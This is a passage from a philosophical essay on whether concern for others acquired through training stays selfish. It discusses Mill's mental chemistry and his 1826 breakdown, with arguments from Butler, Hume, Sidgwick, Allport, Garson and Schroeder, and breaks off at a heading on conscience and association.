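If motives can fuse in this way, Nora's concern for the boy might have come from a love of praise, a fear of blame and the fun of having company, without containing any of them. Conscience, as Mill describes it in *Utilitarianism*, seems to be only partly fused. At its centre is a disinterested feeling about duty, but in real people that feeling is overlaid with sympathy, fear, religious feeling, memories of childhood and the wish for other people's esteem. Many of us can pick out some of these in our own conscience, as we can pick out the taste of the orange.

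Mental chemistry gave the associationists a reply to critics who thought that nothing disinterested could come out of self-interest. However, the reply shows only that the critics' inference is bad. Mill observed that a chemist cannot deduce the properties of sulphuric acid from those of oxygen and sulphur, and has to examine the acid itself. By the same reasoning, we cannot tell from how Nora came to share whether her sharing is still selfish.

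He also thought the history itself needed better evidence than Hartley and James Mill had given. They had traced moral disapproval to an association between certain acts and hateful or disgusting ideas. Mill proposed first checking whether such ideas are present in every case of disapproval. Since their presence would not prove that they cause the disapproval, the investigator should then take an act that people feel indifferent about, connect it in their minds with the same sort of ideas, and see whether they begin to disapprove of it. Mill considered the theory extremely probable but conceded that nobody had tried the experiment with enough precision.

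Mill was also not convinced that association could explain the whole mind. He knew of no plausible hypothesis about how it could produce animal instincts or the corresponding part of human nature. He did not list sympathy among these exceptions, but his view allowed that it might be one.

### How far Mill derived concern from self-interest

Merz (1906), in a history of European thought, took Mill to regard sympathy and benevolence as compounds of simpler elements, not as basic parts of our moral constitution. The philosopher Fred Berger, quoted in *The Worm at the Root of the Passions*, similarly held that Mill seems to have thought sympathy itself arises by association, as we come to feel pleasure in other people's pleasures and pain in their pains. Berger tentatively suggested that this happens simply through our dealings with them. If that is right, Mill differed from his father mainly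 in emphasis.

*Nature* is hard to reconcile with this reading. Mill writes there that all experience shows selfishness to be natural, but he immediately adds that sympathy is natural too, and that any hope of cultivating goodness rests on this. He also argues that people who follow their sympathies without cultivating them are as selfish as anyone else. Theirs is a "sympathetic selfishness", an egoism shared among two, three or four people. They may be delightful to those they sympathise with and grossly unjust to everyone else. Sensitive people can be the most striking examples of this selfishness, because all their impulses are stronger.

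The word "selfishness" is misleading here. A father who would ruin a stranger to get his daughter a better job is selfish in Mill's sense, but he may want her to be happy for her own sake. In that case he has real concern for one person, though none for anyone outside his circle. So the passage is evidence that Mill thought natural sympathy was narrow, not that he thought it was a disguised pursuit of one's own pleasure.

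This fits Mill's general argument in the essay that people are born with capacities, which training turns into virtues. Nobody is born loving cleanliness, for example, but people can learn to love it. Mill left open whether anyone had ever been more benevolent than selfish without teaching or deliberate effort, though he was sure that such people must be extremely rare.

By 1869 Mill was willing to say more about the basis of sympathy. In a note accepting Bain's correction to James Mill's *Analysis*, he wrote that the idea of a pain or pleasure, whoever feels it, is itself painful or pleasant, and that when it is vivid enough it can move us to act without any thought of ourselves. He concluded that care for others is, "in an admissible sense", as much an ultimate fact of human nature as care for oneself. Bain went further. He thought that ideas tend to turn into action, so the thought of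 relieving someone can lead us to do it even against our own pleasure. Mill still explains the action by pleasure and pain, since on his account the thought of another person's misery moves us by hurting us.

In the same note he distinguished sympathy from moral feeling. If the boy's crying distresses Nora, she has sympathy. She acquires a moral feeling when she also connects his crying with something she did, such as taking his train, so that the thought of doing it again holds her back. Even a child born with plenty of sympathy would have to learn that connection. Although he accepted Bain's correction, Mill wrote that we adopt the feelings of others as our own either through the natural force of sympathy or through association, and for the purposes of the theory he did not choose between them.

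Paul gives natural sympathy a supporting role. According to *The Worm at the Root of the Passions*, Mill believed that reading poetry helps us feel what others feel, so that we come to associate pleasure with their pleasures and pain with their pains. Our natural capacity for sympathy, with help from society, then maintains these associations until they seem so natural and necessary that analysis cannot dissolve them. Berger, by contrast, thinks association produces sympathy. What Mill writes in *Nature* favours Paul's reading.

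Crisp may still be right to call Mill a hedonist about desire, since even an inborn sympathy might move people only to seek their own relief. The fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* strongly supports this reading. Mill concludes there that people desire nothing except happiness, and that no one would love virtue for itself if having it gave him no pleasure and lacking it gave him no pain. Yet in the same passage he allows that such a person might still want virtue for its benefits to himself "or to persons whom he cared for". Mill assumes here that people care for others, and he does not reduce this care to a wish for pleasure. His 1869 remark about acting without any reference to self is even harder to reconcile with Crisp's reading.

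The texts best support the view that Mill derived only part of our concern for others from self-interest. He thought people start with some sympathy, but too weak and too narrow to make them good. Self-interest does much to strengthen and extend it, because people need the cooperation of their equals, want their approval and gain when others are kind. But he did not believe self-interest could do this alone. In the 1833 remarks that Priestley describes, Mill argued that no one's personal share of a public benefit outweighs the ease and private ambitions he gives up in working for it, and that only fellow feeling or conscience can make up the difference.

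It is less clear whether Mill thought the concern people end up with is still a desire for their own pleasure. Perhaps he meant that Nora desires the boy's happiness itself, but does so because the thought of it gives her pleasure. This would reconcile most of what he wrote in 1861 with what he wrote in 1869, but he never put it in those terms.

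## Mill's breakdown as evidence about trained motives

At twenty, John Stuart Mill lost interest in the causes that his father, James Mill, had brought him up to serve. His account is worth reading as a case report because his upbringing came close to an experiment that researchers can't run, in which they would train a child's motives for years and then ask the adult what happened to them.

### The education and the question

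James Mill believed that education should attach pleasure as firmly as possible to whatever benefits people in general, and pain to whatever harms them. For a while this seemed to have worked on his son, John Stuart Mill. In his *Autobiography*, the younger Mill dates his ambition to reform the world from the winter of 1821, when he first read Bentham. He identified his own happiness entirely with this aim, and congratulated himself on choosing one so distant that he could always make progress towards it and never fully achieve it.

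In the autumn of 1826 Mill fell into a dull mood, and things he usually enjoyed seemed insipid. He asked himself whether he would be very happy if all the changes he hoped for in institutions and opinions happened at that instant. He answered no and felt he had nothing left to live for.

The mood grew worse over the following months. Mill's favourite books and music no longer moved him, and he became convinced that his love of mankind had worn itself out. Vanity and ambition seemed to have gone too. He told nobody. He thought his father would not understand, and he did not want to hurt him with the news that his plans had failed.

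But he kept working, which he put down to habit and long drilling. He even wrote and delivered speeches at his debating society, though he later remembered almost nothing of that year's speaking. Nobody had taken away Mill's rewards, and an observer might have seen little change in his behaviour, but the feeling behind it had gone.

Mill's question was an imperfect test of whether he still cared about other people. He asked whether the reforms would make *him* happy, not whether he wanted people to have them. If Nora is ill in bed, the thought of the boy playing with her train may give her no pleasure, but she may still want him to have it. Mill tended not to separate wanting something from taking pleasure in the thought of it, since he thought they were the same.

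### Marmontel and Wordsworth

Mill doubted that he could bear this state for more than a year. Within about six months he happened to read the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel and reached the passage where Marmontel's father dies. Marmontel, then a boy, suddenly felt that he would be everything to his family and make up for all they had lost, and he made them feel it too. Mill pictured the scene vividly and cried. He was relieved to find that he could still feel something. Gradually he began to enjoy sunshine, books and conversation again, and to feel some excitement in working for the public good. He relapsed several times, sometimes for months.

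At his lowest, Mill had read all of Byron, hoping that a poet of intense feeling might rouse some in him. It made him worse, because Byron's heroes seemed as worn out as he was. In the autumn of 1828 he read Wordsworth's shorter poems, which helped a great deal. He already loved mountains, but he thought descriptions of scenery alone would have done little for him. He valued the poems for expressing feelings, and thoughts coloured by feeling, in response to beauty. The pleasure they gave did not depend on struggling against some evil, and everyone could share it.

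During his recovery, Mill had worried that life might no longer be enjoyable if reformers succeeded and nobody had hardships left to overcome. Wordsworth's poems convinced him that it would be. They also increased his interest in the feelings and fate of other people, and he concluded that someone who cultivates feelings in this way has nothing to fear from analysis.

### Why Mill thought the training had failed

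Mill accepted that praise, blame, reward and punishment can produce strong desires, and that some of these desires last for life. But he objected that such training attaches a feeling to something it has no natural connection with. For example, sharing brings Nora praise only because her parents supply it.

Mill thought that analysis, the habit of taking ideas apart to see which of them really belong together, strengthens some associations and weakens others. Fire burns, so the more clearly someone thinks about fire, the more firmly he connects it with pain. Analysis also strengthens the links between means and ends, which makes people more prudent. But when someone examines a link that exists only because of his training, he finds nothing in the things themselves to support it, and the feeling weakens, which is why Mill called the analytic habit "a perpetual worm at the root both of the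 passions and of the virtues".

The order of training therefore matters, because a trained feeling can survive if it becomes practically unbreakable before the habit of analysis begins. Mill thought he had learned to analyse too young for his own feelings to become that strong. He compared himself to a well-equipped ship with a rudder but no sail.

If Mill was right, analysis would not turn a benevolent person back into an egoist. On the theory he then held, every pleasure except the purely physical ones comes from association, so the love of fame or money is as vulnerable to analysis as the love of mankind. Only physical pleasures such as food and warmth would remain, and Mill was sure these could not make life worth living. His loss of ambition seems to fit this prediction, although he attributed it to having won some distinction too early, before he had learned to want it badly.

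### Whether gratitude survives analysis

James Mill took the opposite view in *A Fragment on Mackintosh* (1835), an attack on the philosopher and politician Sir James Mackintosh. Mackintosh had complained that Hobbes made personal advantage the only possible motive. James Mill replied that tracing a motive back to pleasure and pain does not abolish it. Someone who knows what gratitude or generosity is made of feels it as strongly, and acts on it as readily, as someone who has never thought about it. He compared this to Newton's discovery that white light is a mixture of coloured rays, which did not lead Newton to deny that it was light.

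James Mill may not have known of the most awkward counterexample when he wrote this, because his son had hidden the breakdown from him. But the two claims do not quite contradict each other. James Mill was talking about learning how a feeling is made up, and white light stays white when we learn what colours it contains. His son was talking about years of practice in pulling ideas apart, which is more like passing the light through a prism. That practice might weaken a feeling even if knowing its composition would not.

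They also had different feelings in mind, such as gratitude and generosity, which usually concern people we have dealings with. The motive that failed in 1826 was devotion to mankind in general, most of whom Mill would never meet.

In the third chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill still held that analysis gradually dissolves moral associations that are wholly artificial. But he now thought that the association between duty and the general happiness could withstand analysis, because our natural desire for unity with other people supports that association. The desire makes the trained feeling congenial to us when we examine it, and makes us want to keep it in ourselves as well as encourage it in others.

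Suppose that Nora's parents had praised her equally for sharing and for never stepping on the cracks in the pavement. At fifteen she thinks about both habits and sees that both came from praise. On Mill's later view she will probably soon stop worrying about the cracks but go on sharing, because she also likes to see other people happy. (Whether the origin of her feeling gives her a reason to distrust it is a separate question.)

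This account is better than the one he gave of his own education, because it explains why analysis might dissolve one association but not another that is equally strong and was formed equally early. But it needs some way to tell which sentiments are natural. If the only sign is that they survive analysis, no evidence could show the theory to be wrong. Mill's tears over Marmontel look like independent evidence of a natural sentiment, since presumably nobody had praised him for crying over such scenes. However, James Mill could have explained the tears by association too, by saying that the thought of someone else's pains reminded his son of his own.

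### What poetry was supposed to do

Scholars who take Mill's diagnosis seriously disagree about what cured him. Michele Green, in *Sympathy and Self-Interest* (1989), complains that others have often overlooked or rejected his own view of the crisis. In her doctoral thesis, *Sympathy, Self-Interest, and the Revision of Benthamism* (1988), she argues that Mill discovered that neither enlightened self-interest nor training by association could link his happiness to other people's in a lasting way. On her account, he came to believe that sympathy could, and he began to recover when he found he was capable of it.

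The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991) treats Mill's life as an "experiment in living" that tested Bentham's ideas. Schliesser (2024) explains in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* that James Mill performed the experiment on his son. The son could refute Bentham's theory because he broke down and the theory offered him no remedy. Anderson thinks a conception of the good must help a person understand both why she fell into a crisis and how she recovered. In her reading, Mill concluded that, apart from physical pleasures, we stay attached to what pleases us only if we see it as valuable in itself.

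*Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature*, an article on Mill and Wordsworth, helps explain why he might have thought so. On Bentham's theory, it does not matter what people take pleasure in, as long as it does not reduce pleasure overall. Mill could therefore have attached his happiness to some quite different distant project, and once he recognised this, his own seemed empty.

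L. A. Paul, in *The Worm at the Root of the Passions*, explains the recovery without supposing that Mill came to believe in any value besides pleasure. In this account, poetry still affects Mill through association, but natural sympathy now supports the association in a way that praise and blame did not. Mill's notes for an 1829 speech on Wordsworth and Byron fit this reading well. He wrote that Wordsworth had taught him to connect joyful states of mind with almost every object, and to multiply himself "in the enjoyments of other creatures".

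Another scholar, Daniel Burnstone, doubts that Mill recommended poetry to foster sympathy. He thinks Mill's aim was people's self-development. Paul answers that this leaves out the problem of motivation, which was how educated people could keep wanting the general good once they had learned to analyse their feelings. But she concedes that the passages Green cites do not clearly link poetry to sympathy.

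Green's and Paul's accounts are compatible, but Anderson and Paul disagree about what Mill came to value, and the *Autobiography* contains support for both. Mill decided that people are happy only if their minds are fixed on something other than their own happiness, such as the happiness of others or an art, which they pursue as an end. This supports Anderson's view of how attachments last. But Mill also wrote that he never stopped believing that happiness is the aim of life, which supports Paul. He may have thought that people need to pursue other things for their own sake even though happiness is what makes a life good.

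### Depression and other explanations

Mill's report is good evidence that a trained motive can fail. His father, a capable and determined teacher, spent years training him to associate pleasure with the general good, but at twenty Mill no longer felt that pleasure. Anyone who thinks such training reliably produces lasting concern for others has to explain this.

It is less clear that the motive had ever been concern for others. Priestley quotes Mill as later admitting that his youthful zeal was not rooted in benevolence, and as remarking that his father's teachings tended to undervalue feeling. Perhaps Mill had mainly learned to love a set of opinions and the company of people who shared them. If so, his education had failed long before he noticed it in 1826.

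The evidence that analysis was to blame is weak. Mill was already in low spirits when he asked himself the question, so the mood may have produced the answer. He also lost his pleasure in music, which he had loved since childhood, and which suggests a general loss of enjoyment. His recovery is even harder for his theory to explain. If analysis had dissolved his associations, they would have had to be rebuilt, which he had thought impossible. Yet within months he again felt some excitement in working for the public good. This was well before he read Wordsworth, and he had not given up analysis. Depression better explains why his feelings returned, because it can suppress feelings without destroying them.

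Mill's breakdown may have had other causes. Crisp connects it with his upbringing but also with a hard year spent editing Bentham's manuscripts. Some biographers see a conflict with his father. George Landow reports his teacher E. D. H. Johnson's suggestion that Mill cried over the death of Marmontel's father because he unconsciously wished for his own father's death. If so, the tears are poor evidence of sympathy, though the idea would be hard to test. Kinzer (2007), in *J.S. Mill Revisited*, still counts the causes and nature of the crisis as controversial.

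According to Austin's *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness*, Mill also drafted the account late, in 1853–54, some twenty-seven years after the events, and then cut emotional passages about his father. She thinks his friend John Sterling influenced how Mill came to see the breakdown by telling him that he struck people as a "made" or manufactured man.

*Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* defends listening to Mill's own account, partly because supposedly more authoritative accounts by others so often silence people with mental illness. That is a good reason to believe what he says he felt, but a weaker reason to believe that analysis wore away his trained feelings, since he could not observe the cause in the same way. James Mill was at least as analytic as his son, yet he worked for public causes all his life. Testing Mill's explanation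 would require comparing people who had received the same moral training but differed in whether they had learned to analyse it.

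## Philosophical arguments about whether acquired concern stays selfish

Mill's breakdown shows that a trained motive can fail, but not what the motive aimed at while it lasted. Egoists often think we can infer this from the training. Parents teach children to be decent by rewarding and punishing them, and this works only because children already want pleasure and dislike pain. So when Nora is kind at five, the egoist says, she must still be seeking the pleasure her parents used to teach her.

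The training plausibly needs a child who starts out selfish, but it is much less clear that the child must still be selfish afterwards. Philosophers were arguing about this before Hartley and James Mill wrote, and some of the best-known arguments are weaker than they look.

### Butler on food and stones

Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), argued from two premises that people cannot want only their own pleasure.

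1. People enjoy particular things, such as eating, being honoured or seeing a friend do well.
2. Nobody can enjoy a thing without already having an appetite or affection for it. Otherwise swallowing a stone would be as pleasant as eating food.
3. Therefore, if Nora enjoys the boy's happiness, she must already have had a desire for his happiness, and this is not the same as a desire for the enjoyment.

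Butler used "self-love" for the general desire to be happy. He contrasted it with "particular affections" such as hunger, ambition, revenge and love of one's neighbour, each of which aims at something outside the person. Someone with only self-love would be miserable, because she would have nothing to enjoy. Butler also pointed out that a man may rush to certain ruin to destroy an enemy. If we believe he does this out of hatred, we have no reason to find it absurd that he would do the same to save a friend out of love.

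The second premise is too strong, because some pleasures don't depend on a prior desire. Henry Sidgwick observed in *Methods of Ethics* that many sights, sounds and smells pleased him although he had not wanted them beforehand. A baby might likewise enjoy warm milk before she has ever wanted any. An associationist needs only such pleasures as a starting point, since he holds that desire grows out of earlier pleasure.

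Even if Butler's premise were true, the desire that a pleasure presupposes might not be an ultimate one. At four, Nora is pleased when the boy accepts the train because she expects praise. Her pleasure does presuppose a desire that he accept it, but she wants that only as a means to praise. Butler could answer that a chain of such desires has to end in a desire for something other than pleasure. But that last desire could be for food, so his conclusion could be true of someone who cares about nobody else.

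### Whether Nora could care on purpose

Francis Hutcheson argued, in Sidgwick's summary, that a person can cultivate kindness for the sake of its pleasures, as a glutton cultivates an appetite, but cannot produce it at will. If kindness were simply a means that people choose for their own benefit, they should be able to adopt it whenever they expect to gain from it. Since they can't, kindness is not such a means.

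Suppose an aunt offers Nora five pounds if she sincerely wants the boy to be happy. Nora can smile at him and hand over the train, but she cannot start wanting his happiness just because she would be paid for it. The best she can do is play with him every afternoon and hope she grows fond of him.

An egoist may object that no desire arises at will. At four, Nora did not decide to want to share; she came to want to because she believed that sharing would bring praise. But her belief was about what sharing would bring, whereas the aunt's offer rewards the desire itself, and believing that a desire would be profitable to have does not usually create it. If the special pleasures of kindness come only to people who already care, as Sidgwick thought, then someone who wants only those pleasures has no direct way to get them.

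Hutcheson's argument therefore works against the idea that people take up kindness as a strategy, but not against association, because association does not depend on choice. Gay's miser did not decide to love money. Nora's parents may likewise have made her fond of other children without her choosing it or even noticing.

### Hume and the simpler explanation

David Hume, in *Of Self-love*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, separated two views that people easily confuse. The cynical view holds that benevolence is hypocrisy and friendship a fraud. The philosophical view, which Hume attributed to Hobbes and Locke, is that a friend may be sincere and still be seeking his own gratification without knowing it. Hume had only contempt for the cynical view but took the philosophical one more seriously, and noted that Hobbes and Locke had lived irreproachable lives.

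Hume called the attempt to break friendship down into self-love a "philosophical chymistry". Mill's mental chemistry has almost the opposite purpose, since it explains how a compound can be unlike its ingredients. Hume argues that people seem to feel kindness, gratitude and friendship, and that the simplest and most obvious cause of a passion is probably the true one. The selfish theory depends on a hidden and intricate cause, so he concludes that we should presume kindness is what it appears to be.

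Hume thought that surprising explanations, though often correct in physics, are unlikely to be correct for passions, because subtle reasoning has so little power over them. People do hide motives from themselves, but the hidden motives are simple. A man who has lost a patron may tell himself that his grief is pure affection, when part of it is for the lost patronage. But if he grieves for a friend who depended on him, he has lost no such advantage. Any self-interest behind his grief would have to rest on very abstruse reasoning, which Hume thought could no more produce a passion than the tiny wheels of a watch could move a loaded waggon.

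Hume's most moving example is a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child and then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from the work. He also argued from hunger. People have to be hungry before they can enjoy eating, though they may later eat for the enjoyment as well. He thought the desires for fame and vengeance work the same way, and he saw no difficulty in supposing that friendship does too. The same pattern would then cover bodily appetites, bad passions and good ones, and Hume considered this the truly simple theory.

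How simple a theory of motivation looks depends on whether we count the kinds of ultimate desire it assumes or the steps it needs to explain an act. Hedonism assumes only one kind of ultimate desire but needs several steps to get from it to a helpful act, while Hume's theory assumes more kinds of desire and needs fewer steps. Hume's argument gives no reason to count steps rather than desires, apart from his claim that intricate motives are too weak to move us.

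That claim is effective against anyone who thinks Nora is secretly calculating, but much less so against the associationists, who don't think she calculates at all. Hume found it hard to see how an interest that a person knows to be imaginary could give rise to a passion, but the miser may love his money even though he knows he will never spend it. The mother's grief doesn't settle what she wanted either. A hedonist can say that she nursed the child because its suffering was unbearable to her. She doesn't grieve for a purpose, so her grief shows how attached she was but not what she hoped to achieve by nursing the child.

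### Sidgwick on games and children

Mill claimed that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same fact. Sidgwick replied that "pleasant" has two meanings. It can mean only "attractive to the will", as when we say that a man does as he pleases and mean that he does what he chooses. In that sense, people desire what is pleasant by definition. "Pleasant" can also mean a kind of feeling, and then Mill's claim is informative but could be false.

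Games gave him a good reason to think that it is. Before a game begins, most players do not care about winning and play for the excitement. But a game is exciting only if the players want to win, and once they are playing, they do. A win then delights them, although the thought of it would not have pleased them an hour earlier. The pleasure of winning cannot explain why they started wanting to win, because winning became pleasant only once they wanted it.

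Butler's second premise seems true of games but is false of smells. His dispute with the associationists is about whether Nora enjoys the boy's happiness because she already wants it, as she would enjoy a win, or without wanting it first, as she would enjoy a smell. In another of Sidgwick's examples, a man acquires an interest in the result of socially useful work that he took up for himself, to relieve his boredom. At first the work is irksome. After a time he wants to achieve its aim, partly through sympathy with the people he works with, and only then does he enjoy it.

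Sidgwick admitted that benevolence is a harder case, because sympathy brings its own pleasures and pains, and a kind person might be seeking those pleasures or escaping those pains. He replied that we can often escape sympathetic pain most easily by thinking about something else. Sometimes we feel an impulse to do so, and we can tell it apart from the impulse to help. He also noticed that a story of real suffering, like a tragedy in the theatre, can be exciting and even enjoyable on the whole. It can still make us want to help, even though we have little pain to escape and helping involves some sacrifice and little pleasure.

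He thought that affection is not always selfless, since people who love someone strongly usually want to be loved back. But he also thought that a person can make a real sacrifice, fully believing that nothing she gets from it will make up for what she loses.

Sidgwick made two points against the view that all our desires grew out of an original desire for pleasure. First, he could find no evidence for it. As far as we can observe, children want things other than pleasure just as adults do. If anything, they aim at pleasure less, because they act more on instinct and reflect less. Earlier still, we cannot tell impulses toward pleasure from impulses toward other things, but that no more justifies calling the vague early impulse a desire for pleasure than calling it benevolence.

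He also argued that the history would matter little even if it were true. He was claiming that people *now* want things other than their own pleasure, even if they once wanted nothing else. Benevolence in particular, he said, may begin in a purely egoistic impulse and still be a desire to do good to others for their sake.

This is the right answer to the egoist who argues from Nora's upbringing, but it is less helpful for finding out whether Nora has in fact changed. Sidgwick's evidence that adults have changed came largely from introspection, and his evidence about children was a general impression.

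He also complained that Mill had confused three questions in the third chapter of *Utilitarianism*: how far sympathy now leads people to keep to utilitarian rules, how far it is likely to do so in future, and how much the pleasures of sympathy are worth to an intelligent egoist. Mill failed to separate the first question from the third because he believed that people desire only their own pleasure. If Mill was wrong about that, Nora's sympathy might move her to give up far more for the boy than she could ever get back in pleasure. Even if everyone became so sympathetic that they were never tempted to put themselves first, it would not follow that this was in their own interest.

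### Slote and the return of the selfish theory

By the middle of the twentieth century, the behaviourist psychologists Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner had recast the associationist account in terms of reinforcement instead of associated ideas. Michael Slote, in *An empirical basis for psychological egoism* (1964), argued that their theories might give egoism the scientific support it had lacked.

1. Our unlearned drives, such as hunger, thirst, sleep and sex, are basically selfish.
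2. All our other motives come from these drives through reinforcement.
3. None of those other motives is "functionally autonomous", meaning that it could keep going without the drives it came from.
4. Therefore all our motives, including kindness, are at bottom selfish.

Butler would have rejected the first premise, since hunger is a desire for food, not for anyone's benefit. The last step is also mistaken, because needing reward is not the same as wanting it. But Sidgwick's reply does not refute the argument, which rests not only on origins but also on Slote's third premise, that the old drives still operate in the adult. Slote presented this premise as a claim of some learning theorists that might turn out to be true, and he acknowledged that psychologists disagreed about it.

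### Allport's sailor

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then sustain themselves. A tree, he wrote, is continuous with its seed, but the seed no longer feeds it. He argued that a child who starts life completely selfish will remain "wolfish and piggish" all her life unless her motives are really transformed.

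One of his examples is a sailor who first goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a rich banker on land, and he longs for the sea more than ever. Another is a young woman who does not want her baby and looks after it only because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes for support in old age. With practice she comes to find joy in looking after the child. He grows up to be a criminal who drains her money and shames her, and the neighbours now blame her for indulging him. She still stands by him, although each of her original reasons for looking after him has either gone or become a reason not to.

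Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a habit when hungry often kept performing it when full. In another experiment he cited, W. C. Olson irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky solution, twice in four days. A month after Olson began, the ears looked healthy under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them far more than usual.

These cases differ in what they prove. The rats show that behaviour can outlast its original cause, but it is implausible that they had come to value clean ears. Some of the effects may also have been temporary. Allport reports that rats kept to a long path only "for a time" after learning a shorter one, and that Olson's experiment did not establish whether the habit was permanent.

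The sailor and the mother are closer to what Allport needed, but he offered them as everyday observations, without records. A hedonist can also accept both, because another reward may have replaced the original one. The sailor no longer needs wages from the sea, but he may long for the pleasure he learned to take in it. The mother may stay loyal because she could not bear the guilt of leaving. To refute egoism, Allport would have to show either that the mother's love does not depend on any reward, or that she wants her son's good for its own sake even though her love does depend on one.

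The psychologist William McDougall objected that if practice turns means into ends, people should develop a passion for walking and getting dressed, which they practise every day. Allport answered that a skill drives us only while we are still mastering it. Interests such as art, science and love last because nobody ever finishes with them. This helps explain why a mother's concern might last, since her child always needs something more. It is harder to apply to a stranger whose trouble is over after Nora helps him once.

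### Garson on aiming at pleasure and learning from it

Allport and Slote both assumed that a motive stops being selfish only if it no longer depends on the old rewards. In *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, the philosopher Justin Garson (2016) drops that assumption by separating two claims that are both called hedonism.

*Inferential hedonism* holds that Nora wants the boy to be happy only because she believes that his happiness will give her pleasure. *Reinforcement hedonism* holds that her ultimate desires, whatever they are for, persist only because they are in fact associated with pleasure for her, even if she has no beliefs about that association. On this view, she can want the boy's happiness for his sake, but she will soon stop wanting it if it no longer pleases her.

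Garson rejects inferential hedonism, partly on evolutionary grounds, and defends reinforcement hedonism. He thinks reinforcement hedonism accommodates both Butler's view that we want things other than pleasure and Bentham's view that pleasure and pain govern us.

Garson draws support from an experiment in which the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson let a rat drink sugar water and made it ill some hours later. The rat still sought out sugar water at the next opportunity, but felt sick as soon as it tasted the drink and quickly lost interest. Garson takes this to show how good and bad feelings can change a desire without being its object. On his reading, the rat wanted sugar water, and nausea ended that desire. The philosopher Chandra Sripada pointed out to him that an inferential hedonist can explain the result just as well, by saying that the rat wanted a pleasant taste and learned that it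 would not get one. Garson agrees, and says the experiment supports his view only if there are other reasons to reject inferential hedonism.

Some people have lifelong desires that are never satisfied, such as a desire for world peace. Garson argues that people enjoy imagining what they want, and that this pleasure is enough to sustain the desire. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes his theory hard to test. Most of us like the thought of getting what we want, so almost any lasting desire will come with some of this pleasure. Mill's breakdown fits the theory fairly well, since he stopped enjoying even the thought of reform and concluded that he no longer cared about mankind. But the breakdown could be explained equally well by depression removing his pleasure and his desire separately.

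Garson mentions a similar possibility, that signals carried by the brain chemical dopamine might both cause pleasure and strengthen desires, without the pleasure itself strengthening them. That would undermine his theory, and he thinks the evidence doesn't yet settle the question. He also concedes that he has no argument that pleasure is the *only* thing that can keep an ultimate desire going.

### Schroeder on reward without pleasure

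Timothy Schroeder, partly in work with the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, developed a theory on which wanting something for its own sake is being in a certain state of the brain's reward system, the system behind reinforcement learning. Desires usually lead to action and affect how pleased we feel, but on this theory neither action nor pleasure is part of what a desire is. So if Nora's reward system has come to treat the boy's happiness as a reward in its own right, she wants him to be happy for its own sake, even though she learned to want it through praise. Schroeder's theory therefore counts against hedonism, although it draws on much the same theory of reinforcement that Slote had used to support egoism.

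Schroeder uses the word "reward" to link learning to desire. In ordinary speech, a reward is something a person gets that she wants. In learning theory, it is whatever strengthens behaviour in a certain way. If these are the same thing, then studying reward in learning will also show us what wanting is. The reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* doubts that they are. We normally call something a reward only if a person deserved it or was knowingly working for something, and we expect it to change her behaviour because she now expects more of the same. A signal in the brain can strengthen behaviour without meeting any of these conditions.

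Schroeder and two colleagues also concluded that hedonism is false, because a person can want to do something for its own sake while her brain produces no signal of pleasure or pain. Garson thinks this goes too far. Some people with Parkinson's disease compulsively seek more of their medication without greatly enjoying it, and studies of rats suggest that wanting and liking depend on partly different mechanisms. But he knows of no well-documented case of someone strongly wanting something while expecting no pleasure from it at all. Only such a case would decisively refute inferential hedonism, which is about what people expect.

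De Font-Reaulx contrasts two answers to the question of what the reward system can learn to treat as a reward. If only innate triggers count, such as rich food, sex and bodily harm, then everything else, including love and science, matters to us only because it predicts them. If achieving goals we have acquired can also count, then the well-being of one's children can be rewarding in itself. Calling the boy's smile a reward for Nora leaves open whether it is valuable for what it usually leads to, like a banknote, or has become rewarding in itself, so that other signs are valuable for predicting it.

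### What argument alone can establish

Philosophical argument can show that the egoist's inference from Nora's upbringing is invalid, but not that her motive has in fact changed.

Introspection does not settle this either, because Mill and Sidgwick both appealed to careful self-observation and reported opposite results. An egoist can add that the real aim is unconscious. Sidgwick admitted that this would be difficult to disprove, because pleasure nearly always follows when we get what we want, but he thought it equally difficult to prove. He argued that if we judge by what happens in the body and ignore what people are aware of wanting, their behaviour seems to aim at survival more than pleasure.

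His remark about sympathetic pain suggests a better test, which is to watch what people do when it is easy to walk away from someone's distress and hard to relieve it.

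## Whether knowing a motive's origin weakens its authority

Suppose Nora's concern for other children has become real, and at fifteen she learns where it came from. Her parents tell her that they praised her whenever she shared because they were tired of quarrels over toys. She still wants other people to be happy. But now that she knows her parents instilled that wish, and her sense that she ought to share, partly for their own benefit, she wonders whether she has any reason to keep either.

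Nora is asking whether she has good reason to keep her feeling. Mill's breakdown raised a different question, whether a trained feeling fades when a person analyses it. Nora's feeling might fade or last whether or not she has good reason to keep it.

### When an origin matters

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of concluding that a belief is false, or an attitude wrong, merely from how someone acquired it. A child who believes that Paris is in France because a habitual liar said so still has a true belief. Similarly, even if Nora's parents taught her to share for selfish reasons, it doesn't follow that she shouldn't share.

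Learning where a belief came from can also remove the justification for it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief happens to be true, since one species grows wild in the north-west. But after the discovery you are no longer justified in holding it, because the pill would have given you the same belief wherever baobabs grew. Philosophers call such a discovery an *undercutting defeater*, meaning that it removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false.

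The origin of an attitude therefore matters when the process that produced it would have done so whether or not the attitude was right, and the person has no other grounds for it. Someone who took the pill but later read a good book on Australian trees has other grounds for their belief about the trees, so the pill no longer matters.

Applying this to Nora takes some care, because a desire is neither true nor false. If she likes marmalade only because her grandmother served it every morning, she has no reason to give it up, and the same may be true of her wish for the boy to be happy. But she also believes that she ought to consider him even when she doesn't feel like it, and that others ought to as well. That belief could be mistaken, so learning about its history could undercut it.

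### Mackintosh on a conscience formed by association

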